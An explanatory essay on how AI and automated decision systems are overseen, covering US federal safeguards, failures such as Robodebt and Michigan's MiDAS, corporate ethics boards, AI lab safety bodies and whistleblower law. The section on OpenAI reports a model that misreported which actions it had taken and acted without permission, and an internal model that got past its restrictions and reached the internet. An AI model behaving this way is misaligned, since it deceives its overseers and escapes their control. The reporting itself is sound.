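The memo lists uses that count as high-impact unless an official explains in writing to the chief AI officer why a particular use does not. For a high-impact system, the agency must test the software and write an impact assessment. An employee who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the reviewer's comments go to the official who decides whether to accept the risk. The system can go live once that official signs and the other safeguards are in place.

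Agencies are supposed to place this decision at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably with someone accountable for the programme's results. At Joan's agency that might be the head of fraud prevention, who knows the work and can't later blame a committee. But that person also has the most to gain from the software, and the reviewer has no power to block it.

Only the chief AI officer may waive a safeguard, and only after finding in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary, and the officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. But the waiver takes effect without OMB's approval, and the memo sets out no procedure for OMB to review or reject it, so in practice the officer who granted the waiver is also its main reviewer.

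That officer also has to promote AI across the agency. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates". An agency may give the job to its chief information officer, who could have bought the system being checked.

The safeguards don't apply to national security systems, or to small, short pilots that the chief AI officer certifies. The memo's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so the safeguards would not have covered the system behind one of the worst failures described below.

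### What agencies had done by late 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or switch off the high-impact systems. Their AI inventories for 2025 listed more than 3,600 uses, 445 of them high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies began publishing the inventories in January, so some of the gaps may have closed by the deadline.

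For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies about the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its high-impact systems in operation. NASA said its only high-impact system had proper guardrails, although its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an update. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing them.

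An agency can also avoid the safeguards by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. Some of these decisions look reasonable, such as the Energy Department's reclassification of two versions of Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, which probably aren't used to decide anyone's benefits. Others are more worrying. Brookings matched systems across two years of inventories and found 32 that had lost their stricter label, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. One downgraded system helps FBI field offices triage threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the system's output was not the principal basis for a decision.

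Agencies with similar work also apply the "high-impact" label very differently. The Department of Health and Human Services gave it to two of its nearly 450 AI uses, while Veterans Affairs gave it to 59%, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact. The EU classifies recruitment software as high-risk.

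Waivers may be rare because agencies can relabel systems as not high-impact instead. FedScoop found one waiver in use, at the Energy Department, which had waived the independent review of a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact. An agency must send a waiver to OMB and renew it every year, but a decision that a system isn't high-impact doesn't expire, and OMB sees it only if it asks.

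The inventories also reveal little about whether oversight works. In OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), the questions about high-impact systems are mostly multiple choice. They cover whether the agency has tested the system, trained its operators and set up an appeal process, but not how often operators override the software or how often they are right to. An agency could truthfully give the best answer to every question while its staff approved every output unread. Some entries contain almost no information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an FBI tool whose output the inventory described as "text".

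Staff cuts have made the promise of human review harder to keep. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, called a human in the loop "untenable" for lack of resources. Rojas would give AI agents minimal privileges and have them report back, provided that the agency manages risk well and monitors its networks. This is a defensible case for moving people from in the loop to on the loop, but his department doesn't seem to meet the condition. Its inspector general found in May 2026 that 73 of its 82 AI uses had no security authorisation and that the department had missed the April deadline, according to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds*. The inspector general could not confirm the total of 82 because the department relied on its offices to report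 their own systems.

The Defense Department is outside the inventory process. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department separately in *Artificial Intelligence*. As of February 2026, the department counted 378 uses of AI. GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The council meant to coordinate the department's work on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 and still had no charter, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

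### Inspectors general and access to records

Inspectors general can disagree with their agency in public, and one did so in September 2026. The Small Business Administration was testing software from the data company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general disagreed, and also found that the pilot was missing from the inventory and that the agency had never convened its AI governance board. The agency accepted all six recommendations, but that does not settle the disagreement about the pilot, because the inspector general can recommend a better way of classifying systems but cannot impose a classification.

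The independence of these offices has become less secure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. At a House hearing in February 2026, members questioned the independence of Agriculture's new inspector general, who had worked in the Secretary's office, according to hearing notes by the Indigenous Food and Agriculture Initiative (2026).

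Both offices later published the critical findings above, which suggests that career auditors can keep working after their chief is dismissed. But those findings concerned missing paperwork, which is a fairly safe subject. A better test would be whether the offices would publish a finding that a system the White House strongly supports treats people unlawfully.

GAO has the advantage of working for Congress, but it depends on agencies for records. It spent 18 months examining the access that teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting project, had to six agencies' systems. Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration did not answer its requests for information, and a third agency disputed its authority, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). Three others gave partial answers.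 GAO insisted that it had a legal right to the information, but when it published its report in September 2026, it still could not establish how much access the teams had. That audit was about data security, but an audit of a fraud-scoring model would rely on the same right of access, and agencies could obstruct it in the same way.

### State laws

Some American states have put similar duties into statute, so a chief AI officer cannot waive them by memo. Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024 requires state agencies to list their high-risk systems and assess their effects. In 2025, Kentucky's Senate Bill 4 created a governance committee and required agencies to tell people when AI helped to make decisions about them. Texas passed Senate Bill 1964 the same year, which sets extra duties for systems that make consequential decisions or are a "controlling factor" in them. Montana's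 House Bill 178 requires that a person in a responsible position review AI decisions that affect someone's rights and have the power to reject them.

Montana's rule is the easiest for someone like Joan to understand and invoke, but it shares the GDPR's problem with nominal reviewers. Texas's "controlling factor" test leaves room for the same argument as the federal "principal basis" test.

### Robodebt

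Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and had most of the checks in the table above. The government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

The software compared the income that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with their annual earnings in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a yearly total, so the software often spread that total evenly over the year. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, lose the job, and correctly report no income while on benefits for the other 13. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so the software would count A$13,000 as unreported income from the time on benefits and calculate a debt.

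Before Robodebt, staff checked each mismatch and could ask the employer for pay records. They handled roughly 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt, the agency sent about 20,000 letters a week at its peak and expected recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply or no longer had payslips, the agency relied on their averaged income. People who had moved house might first hear of the debt from a debt collector.

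In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging of this kind did not fit the law. The proposal to ministers nevertheless stated that no change in the law was necessary. In 2018, an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the practice was unlawful. The department never had the firm finalise it.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. Other members reached similar conclusions. The agency could have appealed and obtained a published ruling, but it accepted the individual losses and kept averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so other people facing the same calculation had no easy way to learn that members had ruled against it.

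The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme as a whole and reported in April 2017. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the scheme's legal basis. The Ombudsman's report recommended clearer letters and better procedures but did not call the scheme unlawful. In this case a weak review did more harm than no review, because the government then cited the report to defend the scheme against its critics.

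The scheme collapsed when a claimant, Deanna Amato, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government conceded the case in November 2019. The Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it.

The lawyers and the tribunal had both found the right answer years earlier, but the lawyers could not stop the scheme, and the tribunal could correct only the debts that people appealed. The Ombudsman could look at the whole scheme but relied on the departments for the facts. A rule that sent every adverse tribunal decision to someone with the power to suspend the calculation might have ended the scheme in 2017.

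In October 2024 Australia replaced its old review tribunal with a new Administrative Review Tribunal, which has a panel for cases that raise wider issues. The government also revived a council that monitors the whole system of administrative review. The Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission wanted a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted this in principle and began consulting on it in late 2024.

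M-25-21 would probably not have covered Robodebt, because the scheme's calculation was arithmetic that followed rules written by people, which isn't AI under the memo's definition. The laws described earlier that refer to "automated" decisions suit a scheme like this better.

### The Netherlands and Michigan

The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents for childcare benefit fraud and often demanded that they repay the full amount, even for small errors. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to check, and not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

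The Dutch Ombudsman, unlike the Australian one, got the main point right in 2017, when it criticised the tax authority's harsh treatment of 232 families. But the country's highest administrative court continued to let the authority demand full repayment until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The software only helped to select cases, and the law and the officials who applied it caused much of the damage, so this figure doesn't measure the model's error rate.

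Michigan does have an error rate. From October 2013 its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud, and the state could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount. The agency later reviewed its own fraud findings up to August 2015:

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

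The agency therefore made about 44,000 false accusations, including almost 10,000 that involved a member of staff. The staff may still have caught most of the software's errors. Suppose the software was equally accurate in both groups, and 85 of every 100 people it flagged were innocent. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 44% without letting any real fraud go, staff would have had to clear about 73 of those 85 people. Catching 86% of the errors is good by the standards of the experiments described earlier, but almost half of the people the staff accused would still have been innocent.

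The two groups probably differed in other ways, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why an agency can't make up for very inaccurate software by adding a reviewer.

### When auditors open the files

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, assessed nine government algorithms against basic requirements for governance, data and models, privacy and IT security. Three passed. The other six had weaknesses that could allow problems such as bias, poor performance or unauthorised access. The sample was too small to give a failure rate for the whole government, but the audit showed that an audit office can assess quite different systems against one set of criteria.

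In 2024 the same office surveyed 70 Dutch public bodies and counted 433 AI systems. Only 5% were in the government's public register of algorithms, and agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used.

American auditors have found similar gaps. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it analysed for 2022. In September 2026 the inspector general for tax administration reported on five high-impact systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) choose whose tax affairs to examine. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reports that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no record of data quality tests. Staff said they had checked the data and found it fit for use. All five systems draw on a data warehouse that, according to its internal web page, should not be used in place of the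 original systems for operational decisions.

Without the missing records, an auditor can't tell whether the IRS selects the wrong taxpayers. Most of these reviews are limited in a similar way, because they find out whether an agency followed a process more often than whether its decisions were right. Michigan's figures are more useful because the agency went back through the cases, although it was reviewing its own decisions.

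The public can check even less. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, and 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of audit triggers would help tax evaders. But journalists and taxpayers can't examine the unpublished systems themselves, which makes the inspector general's access more important.

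### Green's institutional oversight

Most of these checks begin after a system is running. Green, who surveyed oversight policies, wants the main check to happen before launch and the agency's leaders to answer for it. He argues that requiring a human overseer lets leaders praise the software when it works and blame the operator when it fails. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had said the facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time.

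Green's proposal has two stages. First, the agency writes a report to justify using the algorithm. Green considers some uses unacceptable however accurate the software is, such as police facial recognition. For other uses, the justification depends on how much the decision requires individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm is rigorously tested, transparent and accurate enough for what is at stake.

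| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Rely mainly on the algorithm, perhaps with light supervision | Humans decide, unless tests show that the algorithm helps them |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Humans decide, unless tests show that the algorithm helps them | Humans decide alone |

If people and software will work together, the report must also include evidence that the planned oversight works. In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and may not use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and has approved it through a participatory process.

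Joan's agency needs almost no discretion to decide whether two claims share a bank account, but it needs a good deal to decide whether a brother and sister who share an account are committing fraud. It could probably justify letting software find the match, though it would need evidence from trials before showing caseworkers a score of 87.

Robodebt would have had trouble with the first stage. Officials would have had to explain in a public report how an annual average could prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and any welfare lawyer could have read it. They left the legal problem out of the proposal that went to ministers and might have left it out of a public report too, but outsiders could still have criticised the formula.

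One objection is that public approval would be slow. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Veterans Affairs alone disclosed 174 high-impact tools in use or in development. A panel that settled one case a week would need more than three years to review them. Some of those tools help doctors read colonoscopies and breast scans, and patients could suffer while a useful tool awaited approval. Green would require the process only above a certain level of risk, which helps, but most of these tools affect someone's health and might well fall above it. Agencies could group similar tools, as M-25-21 already encourages.

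Delay does much less harm when the system collects money. If Australia had postponed Robodebt for a year, it could still have pursued any genuine debts afterwards. So the case for full public review seems strongest for systems that impose penalties on large numbers of people, and weaker for diagnostic aids that a doctor can check against the scan.

US federal agencies had worked under broadly similar requirements since March 2024, but two years later many had not finished the paperwork. M-25-21 already requires them to stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply, yet the Environmental Protection Agency was still using one that didn't meet all the requirements. A stricter rule would probably work no better unless someone outside the agency could keep the system switched off.

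The other main objection is that evidence about rights and fairness is hard to produce. An agency can often measure accuracy by running the software on several hundred old cases in which it knows the right answer and counting the mistakes. Measuring fairness takes far more cases. Suppose the software wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in one group and 8% in another. The agency needs about 1,050 honest claimants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the second group makes up 2% of claimants, a simple random sample would have to include more than 50,000 people. The agency could deliberately sample more of the smaller group, but only if it knows who belongs to it, and many agencies don't record ethnicity or disability.

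Statistics can't settle other questions about rights, such as whether the Dutch tax authority should have scored parents by nationality. Green leaves such questions to the ban on unacceptable uses and to public approval, but the public may not protect an unpopular group. In 2013, after a scandal over false claims by Bulgarian gangs, Dutch politicians demanded a tougher line on benefit fraud, and a public vote that year might well have approved the risk model. Courts would still need the power to overrule such a vote under anti-discrimination law.

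A silent trial would answer part of both objections. For three months, the software would score real claims while staff decided them as usual, without seeing the scores. The agency would then compare the scores with the staff's decisions and publish the result. No claimant would lose money because of the software during the trial. The agency would need a second, smaller trial to find out how caseworkers respond to the scores. By contrast, M-25-21's exemption for pilots lets an agency try a system on real people with only the safeguards it finds practicable.

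## Who checks AI inside a company, and can they say no?

A company can also run a silent trial before it launches new software, but the result matters only if someone inside the company can act on it. Many large firms, especially banks, divide that job among three groups, an arrangement that the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, calls the three lines model. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies the model to companies that provide AI services. The first line is the department that develops and runs the system, the second is the risk management staff who check that department, and the third is the internal auditors who examine both.

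Suppose a bank plans to grade loan applications with software.

| Line | At the bank | What it can stop | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Developers and loan officers | A wrong grade, or a faulty version of the model | Managers who run the lending business |
| Second | Risk and compliance staff | At some banks a launch; at others nothing, though they can object and escalate | Usually the chief risk officer |
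| Third | Internal auditors | Nothing directly | The board's audit committee |

The second line's power varies most between firms. Under the three lines model, these staff are responsible for challenging the first line but don't have to be able to overrule it, so a bank can adopt all three lines and still leave every launch decision to the managers who want the launch. The auditors are more independent because they report to the board, but they are second-degree overseers because they mostly review decisions after the launch.

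*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) argues that the three lines model could help AI companies find risks that nobody is managing and help directors supervise management. The model's record in British banks is a reason not to expect too much of it. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had blurred, and risk and compliance staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money.

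AI seems to bring the same problem. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked in Ireland and the UK for companies that use AI in their core business. Ten described departments working in silos, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Three mentioned that companies were setting up AI councils or steering committees, which might help if these groups don't assume that somebody else is checking.

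### Written controls and working ones

An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, separates three things that companies call a "control". The stated control is the sentence in the policy, such as "a person reviews every refused loan". The operating control is whatever makes this happen, in this case a loan officer who has enough time, the applicant's documents and permission to disagree. The evidence is the record that it happened in a particular case.

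Uber banned phones at the wheel and its cameras recorded whether drivers complied, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, so the company had no working control.

The article suggests testing a control by asking what triggers it, who carries it out, what they know, what they may do, when they do it, what record they leave, what happens next and whether anyone learns from the result. The trigger is easy to overlook. If the bank's supplier updates its model in March, for example, somebody has to decide whether January's approval still applies.

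An approval in the log shows that someone clicked, but that person may not have reviewed the decision. Suppose the bank's software refuses 4,000 loans a month, and auditors who rework a sample estimate that 3% of the refusals are wrong. Reviewers should overturn about 120 refusals a month if they catch every error, or about 50 if they catch 40%. If the log shows only two, the bank's stated control is correcting very few of the errors.

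### Ethics boards at Google, Axon and Meta

Some companies add a board of outsiders. *Independent Oversight*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists conflicts of interest and a shortage of qualified members as weaknesses of such boards. Three well-known boards also ran into other difficulties.

Google announced an advisory council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, before it had met. The company had picked all eight members. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. The council was to meet four times that year, its members were unpaid, and it had no power to stop a product. Critics of James and people who wanted a politically broader council could both have a point,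 but because the council had so little to do, its authority depended entirely on its members' reputations, which were in dispute.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had more success at first. In 2019 its ethics board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board spent months on a proposal to let police test drones armed with Tasers, and voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Board members had asked him to hold back, and nine of them resigned. Axon paused the project within days of announcing it.

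The board had known that Axon might ignore its vote on the police pilot, but it had not expected the company to announce a much larger plan that the board had never properly reviewed. The board's advice influenced Axon in 2019, when the company asked before committing itself, but not in 2022, when the chief executive was already attached to the idea. Resigning worked better than voting had, although the resignations and the public outcry came so close together that nobody can say which changed Smith's mind. Members can also resign only once. The face recognition decision was not permanent. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could match faces to a watch list.

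Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts, is much better protected. In 2019 Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. Meta chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other early members with them. The board picks its own cases and publishes its reasons, and Meta must carry out its decisions about individual posts unless doing so would break the law.

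That power is real but narrow. By the end of 2021 users had sent the board more than a million appeals, and it had decided 20 cases, overturning Meta in 14. Meta must reply to the board's wider recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. In 2023 the board ruled that Meta had to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily.

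The board's other limit is its access to information. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, Meta declined to answer seven of its 46 questions in full. Later that year the board complained that Meta had not been forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. The board learned the details from press reports based on a whistleblower's documents.

| | Google's council | Axon's board | Meta's Oversight Board |
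|---|---|---|---|
| **Appointment** | By Google | By Axon | First by Meta, then jointly |
| **Budget** | Members unpaid | Under Axon's control | Held in a trust |
| **Access** | Never tested | Good until the company skipped it | Whatever Meta provides |
| **Veto** | None | None | Over individual posts |
| **Publicity** | Ended the council | Helped to pause the drones | Published rulings and replies |

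Funding and a veto explain why Meta's board is still working while Google's lasted nine days. But Axon paused its drones even though its board had neither. For a product that didn't exist yet, the most useful protection would probably have been a duty to consult the board before any announcement, and a right for the board to publish its advice immediately.

### Safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

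OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a model's release until the company addresses the committee's concerns. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the business's board meetings but is not one of its directors. On safety matters, the business's directors must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' returns.

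Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board, even now that it is listed on the stock market, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). The trustees pick their own successors. But they can't veto a particular model. If they objected to an imminent release, they could complain to the directors and replace some of them in time for a later one.

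Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If that clause survived the stock market listing, the trust is safest while investors are content with it. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* summarises a critique that calls the trust weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. "Opaque" seems the fairest of the three, because no public dispute has tested the trustees and outsiders can't tell how they would react to a dangerous but profitable model.

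OpenAI's earlier board did face such a test. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. It had the legal power to do this, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The directors had explained very little in public, which made it hard to take their side. A sale of employees' shares was also pending, so many staff had a lot of money at stake in the outcome.

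### The model that OpenAI did not release

An internal check stopped a release in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped its plan to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in a story that CNA carried as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Mint, gives a fuller account.

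Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, told the Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had and hadn't taken. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. But it was less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less often when a task became difficult. Jain described this as a trade-off, since a model that keeps working through obstacles is also more likely to go beyond its instructions.

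This is better evidence of oversight than any organisation chart. OpenAI gave up a product because the model did not meet the standard set for it, even though the model was more capable than earlier ones and OpenAI competes with Anthropic for software developers. It announced the decision a day before its annual conference for those developers. In Mondaq's terms, the stated control operated and left evidence.

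It is less clear who said no. The reports credit researchers, Jain's department and "the company", and do not describe any role for the board's committee. A safety department that works on the models as well as testing them seems to fall between the first and second lines. If managers agreed with its findings, nobody had to overrule anyone, and it remains untested whether the safety staff could stop a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

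OpenAI also had reasons to be seen acting carefully. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators think the companies' warnings serve to win public favour and shape regulation. That could explain the publicity, but it doesn't reduce the cost of shelving a finished model.

A release check also misses whatever happens before release. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Jain said that OpenAI's bar is particularly high for models it gives to users. But many of the year's known security incidents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never meant to release, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. On 20 September, one of these models, which was in training and supposedly cut off from the internet,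 found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged it after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models, which is a stronger step than refusing a launch.

### The campaign against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to the organisers' own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories included people who want AI development to slow down and people who want it to speed up.

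In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the organisers accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage. They also accuse the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills and of abandoning a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it will handle dangerous capabilities.

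The broken promise bears most directly on whether anyone inside the company can say no. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the replacement as published goals against which the company grades itself. It also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who justified the change to Time magazine by saying that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

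Anthropic did not immediately respond when asked about the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). It did defend itself before and after the statement. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a similar list of charges from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin by naming decisions that had cost the company something. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, lists among these delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

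On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he denied that any particular incident had prompted the delay and said it would grow if safety work was not far enough along. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused general releases of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained one for AI research. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The share price rose 15.9% that day, so the delay did not visibly worry investors.

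Kaplan reasonably argues that the world may be no safer if one careful company stops and the others don't. But under the old promise, an Anthropic employee who thought a model too dangerous could point to a rule and ask why the company wasn't following it. Under the new policy, the same employee can point only to a goal and a disappointing grade. The six-week delay shows that the company can still slow down when its chief executive wants to, but not that anyone else can make it slow down.

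The critics' conclusion is broader than their evidence. As Exame points out, the letter is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models. Weakening a pledge and lobbying on bills are good reasons to distrust how a company describes itself, but they don't show how its models compare with those of rivals that promised less to begin with.

### Can employees oversee their employer?

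The best argument for having insiders check AI is that they see problems early. OpenAI's testers knew before any customer could use Astra that it misreported its own actions. An outsider would have needed access to the model, the test results and a record of what it had actually done, and a company can refuse all of these.

The argument against internal checkers is that their employer decides their pay and promotion. Suppose an analyst at the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that a flaw in the loan software will cost the bank €20 million, and that fixing it would delay the launch and cost €500,000. The bank should fix it, since the expected loss is €2 million. But the analyst will lose a €10,000 bonus if the launch is late. If the analyst stays quiet and the flaw comes to light, the analyst would lose perhaps €50,000 in earnings, but a 10% chance of that is an expected loss of only €5,000.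 The analyst is therefore better off financially staying quiet, even if everyone on the board sincerely wants to hear about flaws. The bank could correct this particular problem by no longer tying the bonus to the launch date.

The interviews by McCormack and colleagues suggest that such pressures are common, though the researchers recruited their 15 participants through their own professional networks. Six described a conflict between fairness and profit, and six said they lacked the time or resources to test for bias and reduce it. Thirteen said companies were rushing AI into use without proper attention to risk. Only two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off on compliance, but both worked in IT infrastructure or security, where formal certification is routine. The researchers counted what people brought up in conversation, so the study can't show how often a conflict changed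 a decision.

Money may not be the main difficulty at AI developers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that its staff understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Fortune (2026) reports. According to Coxon, they believe that no rival would be as responsible and that they therefore have the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. An honest employee who believes this can still find a reason to approve each model, and changing the bonus scheme would not remove that reason.

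Employees do sometimes have power, however, when they act together. At Google, a petition helped end an ethics council, and at OpenAI, the staff defeated the board. In both cases, they were opposing the people appointed to provide oversight. A single safety reviewer with an unwelcome finding has far less leverage.

### Protection for people who speak up

That reviewer can take concerns outside the company, if the contract and the law allow it. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the terms. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* reports that Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses into severance agreements, and backed off after OpenAI was criticised. *Archive* (2026), from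 the AI risk careers group 80,000 Hours, lists an October article about OpenAI firing three staff who worked on keeping its models monitorable, and a November one criticising "fresh clauses gagging staff" in the industry. A company may have good grounds for dismissing someone who works on safety, but colleagues who don't know the grounds will have to guess at them.

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by forbidding developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief directors on the reports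 every quarter.

SB 53's definitions leave out some workers and some harms. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who happens to find a problem may have to rely on older laws. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. An employee of the bank who finds that its loan software is unfair to immigrants would get no help from SB 53. A federal law could also override state rules like this one. But Anthropic says the draft federal bill it circulated would leave whistleblower laws to the states, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

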